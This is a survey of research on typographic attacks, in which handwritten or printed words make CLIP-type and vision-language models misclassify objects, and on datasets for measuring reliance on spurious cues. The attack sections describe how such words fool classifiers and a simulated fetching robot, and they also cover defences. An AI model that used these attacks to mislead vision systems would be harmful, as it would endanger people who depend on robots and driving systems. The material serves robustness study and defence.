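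The standard example comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder describes another of their pictures, in which the word "pizza" led CLIP to classify a dog as a pizza. In a third picture, from the 2021 paper, they printed "iPod" eight times over a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The text may hide much of the animal, but that would not explain why CLIP chose "iPod".

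Researchers at OpenAI, which developed CLIP, found individual units in the model that responded to both a thing and its written name. One responded to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

These units suggest that CLIP represents what a word means, but it could also be responding to how the letters look. To test this, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, used pairs of words that mean the same but look different, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. They report that appearance and meaning compete in a model's early layers.

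### Photographs with the word removed and restored

A few striking pictures cannot show how common the fault is. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the pictures with nine different phones, indoors and outdoors, and used 206 different words or short phrases. Each photograph has three versions:

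- The original shows the handwritten word.
- In the clean version, the researchers painted over the word in the note's own colour. The blank note stays in the picture.
- In the typed version, they put the same word back digitally, in one standard font and the colour of the original ink.

The original and clean versions have the same object, camera, lighting and note, and differ only in the word. A drop in accuracy from the clean version to the original therefore cannot come from the note covering something or drawing attention away from the object. The typed version tests whether researchers can add words by computer instead of photographing real notes.

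The CLIP-type models chose between two labels, the object and the written word. Across 99 models, average accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than without it, and 36 points lower with the typed word. Guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the model usually chose the word, which general confusion could not explain. The choice is artificial, because even a model that represented the whole scene correctly would have to pick one of the two labels and could not answer "a clock with a note that reads taxi".

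Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones. Typed words mislead CLIP-type models somewhat more than handwritten words do, perhaps because they are easier to read. The published averages imply that when a handwritten word misled one of these models, the typed word on the same picture also did so 95% of the time. For generative models the figure was only 62%, although the two kinds of word lowered average accuracy by similar amounts.

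Accuracy on pictures with handwritten words depended heavily on training data. For one vision transformer design, ViT-B/16, it ranged from 68% to 92% across training collections. It was 89% after training on an unfiltered web collection and 71% after training on only the pictures and captions from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP scored as matching well. This is likely because CLIP gives high scores to pictures whose printed words repeat the caption, so the filter keeps examples in which reading the words helps a model match picture to caption. The drop in accuracy had no noticeable relation to the number of parameters in a CLIP-type model, but larger handwritten notes lowered accuracy more.

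### Generative models and the size of the language component

Westerhoff and colleagues also asked generative models what the picture showed, again with the object and the written word as the only options. They randomized the order of the options so that a tendency to answer "a" could not produce the result.

| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
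| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

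The LLaVA models are the most informative comparison because all three process images with the CLIP model in the first row. On its own, CLIP chose the written word about two thirds of the time. With the largest language model attached, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so the output of CLIP's image encoder must still have contained usable information about the object.

Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion than with 4 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Replacing LLaVA's image encoder with one that had scored better on the test didn't clearly make it more robust either, and it lowered overall performance.

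GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the commercial models of late 2026. It would also be hard to rank newer models with this test, since GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points. A harder test would include questions about the writing as well as the object.

### The attention heads that carry the text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that let a written word affect the answer. The CLIP models are vision transformers that classify an image from a summary position, which draws on all the image patches. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and control how much information one position takes from each of the others.

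The researchers added wrong class names to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained probes on the summary at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a probe could identify the word with more than 99% accuracy in every model tested.

To find the heads responsible, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head:

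text score = attention from the summary to patches with text / attention from the summary to all patches

Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few had much higher scores, all in the second half of the network. The repair then takes four steps:

1. Rank the heads by text score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head by setting its contribution to the summary to zero.
3. Leave it off if this raises accuracy on pictures with misleading words. Otherwise, switch it back on.
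4. Move down the ranking, and stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have not helped.

The repair switched off between 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the second-smallest. The arrows in the table show accuracy before and after the repair. The last column shows results from a word-recognition test in which the model chooses from a short list of words.

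| CLIP model | Ordinary pictures | Misleading words | Misleading words, text blurred instead | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

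Switching off the heads recovered most of the accuracy lost to misleading words and hardly affected ordinary pictures. The model also lost reading ability, which supports the explanation that these heads carry text. A second experiment, in which the researchers adjusted the heads gradually, supports it too. The less information the heads took from the image patches, the less often the model chose the written word.

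The fourth column shows a comparison in which Hufe and colleagues ran an ordinary text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found. Blurring worked better than the repair in all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. It adds work for every picture, while the repair is done once, but it is the better first option for someone who only wants to protect a CLIP classifier from misleading words.

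Switching off the heads also worked on a medical CLIP-type model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of images, added text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Learned prompts and a faster search for the heads

Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, leaves the model's image-processing part unchanged. It learns an artificial word from examples of misleading text and puts it in front of every class name, so that the labels match the objects in images more closely than the writing. Liu, Ye and colleagues compared it with Dyslexify and a new way of finding the attention heads in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026).

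Their method checks whether text patches contribute more than other patches to random directions in each head's output. It needs 1,280 pictures without class labels and takes less than a minute on one GPU. The table gives average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. The averages for the unmodified models were calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Unmodified | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Liu and colleagues |
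|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, 1,000 pictures | 55.1% | 63.6% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Disentangling, under 200 pictures | 51.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| PAINT, 110 pictures | 54.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-100 with realistic signs and labels | 57.7% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

Liu and colleagues gave Dyslexify the same small share of ImageNet that they used for their own method. With all the data from its original study, Dyslexify improved slightly on the first three tests but still did worse on average than the new method. Dyslexify did better in some cases, such as on PAINT with ViT-L/14. The comparison also leaves out blurring, the strongest competitor in the earlier study.

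The same approach did little for generative models. Liu and colleagues switched off text-focused heads in the image-processing parts of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy on questions about objects in pictures with misleading words rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Liu and colleagues call these gains substantial in their abstract, which is hard to accept. Hufe and colleagues had warned that repairing the summary might not protect generative models, because these models also use information from the individual patches. Liu and colleagues switched the heads off for the patches too, so the text presumably still reaches the language model through other heads.

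### Ignoring a note and reading a road sign

A driving system should recognise a pedestrian regardless of the text on their T-shirt, but it also has to read road signs. A defence that stops a model from reading any text would pass most of the tests above but be useless for driving. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, which uses the same photographs to measure how well a model ignores text and how well it reads it.

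The researchers started with photographs that already had questions about the writing in them, and added multiple-choice questions about the objects. They then made copies of the photographs and added a misleading word or phrase to each. For object questions, the added text named one of the wrong options. For questions about writing, a language model supplied a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop". The added text never covered the existing text, so the right answer was always visible.

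The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The prompt-based defence is an instruction to reason step by step about the objects. The two kinds of fine-tuning differ only in whether the training pictures with misleading words come with object questions alone or with both kinds of question.

| Version | Objects | Objects, misleading word | Reading | Reading, misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
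| Step-by-step prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuned on object questions | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Training on object questions alone almost eliminated the errors caused by misleading words, but the model lost much of its ability to answer questions about writing. In the 13-billion-parameter version, reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training on both kinds of question gave nearly the same protection and slightly improved reading, so the trade-off is avoidable, at least when the question makes clear whether the writing matters. The step-by-step prompt lowered all four of the smaller model's scores in the table, although it helped when the model had to name objects without a list of options, raising its score with misleading words from 35.3 to 43.9. On the multiple-choice questions, the prompt raised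 the larger model's accuracy with misleading words from 68.3% to 78.7% but lowered its reading accuracy by four points.

The fine-tuned models may have learned a new shortcut. In these multiple-choice questions, the added word always names a wrong option, so a model can improve by rejecting any option it sees written in the picture. Both fine-tuned models did slightly better with the misleading word than without it, as they would if they followed this rule. They also improved at naming objects without a list of options, so the rule can't explain all of the improvement. Adding pictures in which the writing correctly names the object, such as a labelled jar of honey, would show whether a model rejects written names automatically.

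Another approach is to give the image-processing part of the model a written instruction along with the picture, so that it represents either the object or the text. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that an instruction to ignore text made such a system more robust to class names printed across ImageNet photographs. This suits tasks where the choice between object and text can be made in advance, but driving a car requires both at once.

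### A household robot that fetches the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested how a misread label affects a robot that fetches objects. They worked entirely in simulation. The robot explores a furnished home to look for a requested object, then picks it up and carries it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface near the robot's route, where the robot would see the sticker before the real object.

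The unmodified robot uses an object detector that is not vulnerable to written words. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to decide which detected item was the requested one, as some other robot systems do. Whenever an item matched the request closely enough, the robot marked the item's location on a 3D map as that of the requested object.

Without a sticker, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed another 49 only at the last step, putting the object down. The researchers used these 59 tasks so that they could blame a wrong choice on the sticker and not on the robot's usual failures. With the sticker added, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three, because the word was visible behind the knife.

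The experiment is useful mainly for showing how a brief error can persist. In some runs, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then returned to the stored location to pick it up, without checking again what was there. The 67.8% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would fail, because it covers only 5% of the tasks, the researchers placed the stickers to be easy to see, and the fault exists only because they added CLIP.

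Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, a study that misled robotic vehicles in more than 87% of real-world trials using signs with optimised wording and appearance.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards, none of which they tested: confirming an object from several angles before storing it on the map, checking it again just before grasping, and treating any item with printed text as suspect until a second check. The first two would catch an error caused by a single bad view. They might do little against a legible sticker, since CLIP could misread it from every angle and again just before grasping. The third is more promising if the second check uses something other than CLIP, such as the item's shape or the original detector.

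## Choosing a dataset of spurious correlations

ImageNet-9, CounterAnimal and ImageNet-W test models that are already trained. To compare ways of training a model, researchers also need training images in which a known cue predicts the label, and test images in which the cue no longer predicts it. Several standard datasets supply both, but a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

### How Waterbirds is made

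Waterbirds is among the most widely used of these datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built it in four steps.

1. They took photographs from CUB, a collection of 200 bird species that comes with an outline of each bird.
2. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbird", and every other species "landbird".
3. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest.
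4. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, and in the validation set used to choose settings, they put half of each kind on each background.

| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land, typically the group with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much a training method can learn from a few dozen images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured this by training ResNet-50s with and without the 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird type. Group DRO, in the second row, minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss.

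| Training method | Worst group, all images | Worst group, without the 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Final layer refitted on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Without those images, both remedies did worse than standard training. A high score on the full dataset shows that a method makes good use of rare exceptions, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on training data that has none. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) point out that methods that look for shortcuts in a model's errors also need exceptions in the held-out images, and that Waterbirds and CelebA contain such exceptions but most collections do not.

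Roder and Schweighofer's own method cuts out the birds automatically and pastes them onto other backgrounds during training. It still reached about 92% without the 240 images. But Waterbirds suits this method unusually well, because the method repeats the procedure that created the test images.

The baseline's score also depends heavily on the training settings. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, standard training scored 60.0% on the worst group with ordinary settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the training set. Group DRO scored 76.9%, 84.6% and 86.0% with the same three settings, so its improvement over standard training ranged from 17 to 79 points. A fair comparison therefore has to use the settings that work best for standard training when measuring the baseline.

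Average accuracy on Waterbirds can mislead too. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training set, so the two common groups make up 95% of the average. Roder and Schweighofer use the plain average over the test images, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Landbirds with the wrong label

Some of the birds labelled as waterbirds live on land. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee as waterbirds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird. The errors may come from a text search for the waterbird name "tern", which also appears in "Western" and "Eastern".

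Although only three of the 200 species are mislabelled, they make up a noticeable part of the worst group. CUB's test set has 5,794 photographs, or about 29 per species, so some 87 test images have the wrong label, and about half of those are on land. If waterbirds are as common in the test set as in the training set, around 670 test images are labelled as waterbirds and set on land, and 6% to 7% of them actually show landbirds. A model that identified every bird correctly would score only 93% or 94% on this group, though a network could score higher by learning the wrong labels from the training set. Differences between methods that already score above 90% are therefore hard to interpret.

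Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, corrected the labels and removed images whose background already contained another bird, because a picture labelled "landbird" could then show both kinds. On the corrected set, standard training scored 80.8% on the worst group, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. The corrections probably explain only part of that difference, since Roder and Schweighofer's standard network reached 74.9% on a training set with the original group sizes.

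CUB has labeling errors of its own. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version that leaves out 119 photographs because their true species was not among CUB's 200. Most confusion between similar species shouldn't affect Waterbirds, because similar species, such as two kinds of gull, usually belong to the same class.

### Five other datasets

CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%) show blond men. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues' standard network had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

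CelebA has many other labels, so researchers can use it to test what happens when they define the groups badly. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training, which suggests that even a rough stand-in for the cue can improve worst-group accuracy. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for such comparisons, because its binary gender labels come from outside annotators and reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

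Colored MNIST adds colours to handwritten digits so that the colour predicts the label. Researchers can set the correlation to any strength and train a network quickly, but a coloured digit is much simpler than an object in a cluttered scene.

MetaShift and NICO++ use real photographs grouped by setting. The usual MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious cue. NICO++ covers everyday objects, plants and animals in six conditions, such as grass, water and dim light. *Spawrious* criticizes MetaShift and NICO (the predecessor of NICO++) for labeling settings without building in an explicit correlation between setting and class.

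The Spawrious dataset has 152,064 images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. Stable Diffusion generated the images from prompts made by filling in a template with a breed, fur colour, pose, place and time of day. A second model captioned each image, and the dataset includes only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog".

Spawrious comes in two designs, each with three levels of difficulty:

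- *One-to-one.* Each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single background. In the hardest version, most bulldogs are in the jungle during training and all of them are on mountains in the test, where the training images showed dachshunds.
- *Many-to-many.* Two breeds appear only on one pair of backgrounds and the other two only on another pair. The pairs swap in the test, and the training images contain no exceptions.

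Networks scored 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. On the hardest many-to-many test, a ResNet-50 scored 58.7% after standard training and 68.9% with the best of five other methods. The networks made the expected errors, such as misclassifying bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds. Every breed already has the same number of images, so balancing the classes is not an available remedy. *Spawrious* cites work showing that balancing solves most of the problem in Waterbirds and CelebA.

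| Dataset | Images | Label and cue | Correlation in training | Groups labelled | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto scenes | Type of bird; background | 95% | Yes | Wrong labels, and only 56 images in the rarest group |
| CelebA | Real photographs | Hair colour; gender | 0.85% of images are blond men | Yes | Groups may differ in more than gender |
| Colored MNIST | Digits with added colour | Digit; colour | Set by the researcher | Yes | Much simpler than photographs |
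| MetaShift | Real photographs | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | Not built in | Yes | Most methods score about the same |
| NICO++ | Real photographs | Object; one of six conditions | Not built in | Yes | The cue is not the main difficulty |
| Spawrious | Generated | Dog breed; background | 87% and 97%, or 100% | Yes | Possible traces of the generator |

### Control or realism

Pasting lets researchers put the same bird on land and on water, so its pose, size and sharpness stay the same and only the background changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) also composes test images from separate parts, and can therefore measure accuracy on every combination of cues using the full test set. The drawback is that the images are unrealistic, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest, lit from a different side than the trees. All the birds in Waterbirds are cut-outs, so pasting alone can't reveal the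 label. A thin rim of the original scene left around a bird could, because a waterbird's rim would more often show water.

Collected photographs look natural, but their groups can differ in more than the spurious cue, as those in CounterAnimal do. Cats outdoors may be further from the camera than cats on a sofa. A blond man's hair may be shorter than a blond woman's, which leaves fewer pixels for judging its colour. A network that ignored the cue might still do worse on such a group. Low worst-group accuracy on real photographs is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the same score on pasted ones.

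Choosing which real photographs go into the training set is a compromise between the two. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses this approach for 13 pairs of objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Each training set has 2,000 images, half with the main object and half with the companion object. Between 2.5% and 97.5% of the companion images also show the main object, depending on the training set. Every picture is real and the strength of the correlation is set exactly, but the photographs with and without the companion can still differ in pose or size.

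### Generated images and how to check them

Image generators may offer both control and a natural look. According to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), sets of generated faces remove many misleading correlations that are hard to control in real photographs, such as those with the background. In 2026, Roder and Schweighofer introduced Spurious Vehicles, which has four kinds of vehicle in four settings and a many-to-many correlation like that of Spawrious.

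*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) notes that image generators can still leave artificial traces, so adding more generated training images does not always improve accuracy. If one generator makes all the images with the same template, as in Spawrious, its traces are less likely to predict the label, though they could if it draws one breed differently from the others. A caption check for the word "dog" would not catch a generated corgi that looks like a labrador.

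A generator may also have learned the correlation the test is meant to break. Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from each of several prompts and showed them to a CLIP model trained further on ImageNet. The model recognised the peafowl in every picture made from "a photo of a peafowl". With "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". The researchers say these pictures contain no fire trucks, but anyone repeating the test should check this by eye, because a generator asked for firemen may well add one.

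The plain prompt is an essential control. In the same study, the model recognised only 47.5% of Mexican hairless dogs when the prompt mentioned only the dog, and 0.9% when the prompt put the dog in the lap of a man reading a newspaper. Without the first figure, the added context would seem to cause almost all the errors.

SpuriVerse is a 2025 test built from GPT-4o's errors. People checked its generated pictures, and Yang and colleagues edited the descriptions where necessary. The pictures with and without the cue came from the same generator, so both sets had the same style. All 15 models were more accurate on the generated pictures with the cue than on the original photographs. Yang and colleagues think the generated scenes are less complex. A model's score on generated images may therefore overstate its accuracy on real ones, even when the comparison between the two generated sets is fair.

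### Why the datasets disagree

Bell and colleagues compared published scores for 22 training methods. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA and negatively with scores on NICO++. Refitting the final layer on balanced groups was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

They propose three requirements for a useful dataset:

1. *Standard training must fail on some groups.* They measure how much a standard network's accuracy varies between groups, as a standard deviation.
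2. *The dataset must separate the methods.* They measure how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.
3. *The dataset must agree with similar ones.* They measure whether it ranks methods more like the datasets that resemble it than like those that don't.

To decide which datasets are similar, they train one network in the standard way and another that gives rare groups more weight, then compare them on the worst group:

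K = log (probability of the correct labels under the reweighted network / probability under the standard network)

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the background instead. For the third requirement, they plot each dataset's agreement with the others against the difference in K. The last column below shows how steeply agreement falls as that difference grows, so higher is better.

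| Dataset | K | Variation between groups | Variation between methods | Agreement with similar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 photographs | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
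| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |

Bell and colleagues made two of these datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. In Animals vs. Plants, the spurious cue is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect.

They conclude that the ImageNet-9 photographs fail all three requirements and that Animals vs. Plants fails the third. The other datasets in the table pass, and so does NICO++. The ImageNet-9 result applies only to the unaltered photographs, which have no background labels, not to the test that swaps backgrounds. The line between passing and failing is also a matter of judgement, since MetaShift separates the methods hardly better than ImageNet-9 does. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the top scores in the last column, but they probably raise each other's scores because they contain the same kind of birds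 and have the same K.

NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so giving rare groups more weight made the network worse on its worst group. This suggests that something other than the correlation makes that group difficult, which could explain why the ranking differs so much from the Waterbirds ranking.

Chance may be another reason. Three of the NICO++ scores in Bell and colleagues' own experiments are 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, as expected if the worst group had 15 test images and each score averaged three runs. A lead of 2.2 points would then mean one more photograph classified correctly in one run. The best method on Waterbirds is also unsettled. In the same experiments it was LISA, which blends pairs of training images, rather than refitting the final layer.

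### Group labels and pre-training

Many methods train without group labels but use them to choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Having these labels can matter more than the choice of method. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list worst-group accuracies on CelebA for three methods with and without group labels in the validation set. Without the labels, Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first network got wrong, fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The other two fell from 77.2% to 24.4% and from 64.4% to 36.1%. All three then scored below standard training, which reached 47.2%.

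Waterbirds makes choosing settings even easier, because its validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this is unusual. If they had set aside a random fifth of the skewed training images, the validation set would have had about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single bird would have changed that group's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Someone who doesn't know the cue in advance should look only at results where the researchers chose the settings without group labels.

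Most of these comparisons also use networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes and many dog breeds. These networks can already recognise much of what the task requires, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed with plain grey backgrounds. A method that succeeds on Waterbirds may therefore only redirect the final decision towards features the network already has. That is useful for photographs of animals, but it is weak evidence that the method would work on industrial parts or tissue samples, for which the network may not have learned the features. Repeating the comparison with a network trained from scratch, or pre-trained on unrelated images, would show how much a method depends on ImageNet pre-training.

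Large pre-trained models can also be tested on Waterbirds without further training, but the results are hard to interpret. Roder and Schweighofer report worst-group accuracies of 31.5% for a CLIP model and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, which they prompted to ignore the background. Neither model had seen the dataset's definition of a waterbird. A bird on a lake is a waterbird in one ordinary sense of the word, so some of these errors may come from the wording of the label.

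### Finding the dataset closest to the problem

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid dataset with the nearest K, and use the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. Following the advice gave the highest worst-group accuracy in five cases, including one tie. On MetaShift it scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for the method with the best average over all valid datasets. Averaged over the eight datasets, the simpler rule of using the method with the best average did at least as well, scoring 72.3% compared with 71.8%.

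K is also too crude to use alone. Waterbirds (1.32) and CheXpert (1.35) have almost the same K, but the cue is a pasted background in Waterbirds and the patient's race and gender in CheXpert's X-rays. It makes sense to match the kind of cue first and then the training conditions. For data with a few known exceptions, Waterbirds with corrected labels is a reasonable choice. For data with no exceptions, Waterbirds without its 240 exceptions or the many-to-many version of Spawrious is closer. UrbanCars is more suitable if several cues predict the label at once.

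A developer with enough labelled photographs can do better by resampling them, as in the COCO experiments, to make training sets with weak and strong versions of the suspected correlation. The test set should contain at least a few hundred images of the rarest combination. An accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way with 15 images, and about 4 points with 400.

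## Reducing several shortcuts at once and checking the result

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test whether a repair for one spurious cue makes a model rely more on another, which a dataset with only one known spurious cue can't show. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickups and vans. The background and the object can each be urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or rural (a forest road, a cow).

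### Two cues in one dataset

In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time. The object also matches 95% of the time, independently of the background, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of each combination:

- Both match: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%
- Unusual background, usual object: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- Usual background, unusual object: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%
- Both unusual: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

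*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,610, 190, 190 and 10 images for each type of car. The test set has 125 images of each of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

Li and colleagues first calculate accuracy with the test groups weighted by their training shares, which shows how the network does on data like its training data. The loss for a cue is the drop below that figure when the cue is unusual. A ResNet-50 after standard training had these results:

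| Test images | Accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 97.6% | |
| Unusual background | 82.3% | 15.3 |
| Unusual object | 86.4% | 11.2 |
| Both unusual | 28.4% | 69.2 |

The loss with both cues unusual is far larger than the sum of the other two losses (26.5 points), so testing one cue at a time would have badly underestimated the problem. When only the background is misleading, the object cue still favours the right answer and often compensates, but when both cues are misleading, the car itself has to outweigh them.

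### How a repair for one cue raises errors from another

Li and colleagues then tried training methods that use group labels, including Group DRO and domain-independent training, which gives each kind of background or object its own final classifier. They sometimes provided labels for only one cue.

| Training | Same mixture | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual object | Loss, both unusual |
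|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Domain-independent, background labels | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Domain-independent, both kinds of label | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

(The standard network differs slightly from the earlier one because the researchers used only background labels to decide when to stop its training.)

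With only background labels, Group DRO cut the background loss by more than two thirds but more than doubled the object loss. With only object labels, it reduced the object loss and increased the background loss. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole and conclude that reducing one shortcut amplifies the other.

Alavi shows that the object loss can grow even if the network doesn't rely on the object more than before. Suppose a network adds up evidence, with 2 points for the car, 3 for the background and 2.5 for the object. The points for a misleading cue are subtracted, and the network is right when the total is above zero.

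| Image | Total before | Total after the network stops using the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Unusual background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Unusual object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both unusual | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The object counts for 2.5 points throughout. Images with an unusual object go from being classified correctly to incorrectly because the background no longer helps to outweigh the object. The lowest total still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5.

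The domain-independent results with background labels are similar. Accuracy was 67.7% when only the object was unusual and 69.5% when both the object and the background were, so the background hardly mattered any more. After standard training, accuracy with both unusual had been 29.3%. These results fit Alavi's explanation but don't rule out that the network also came to rely more on the object. A more direct test would be to swap only the object, both before and after the repair, and compare how much the network's score changes each time.

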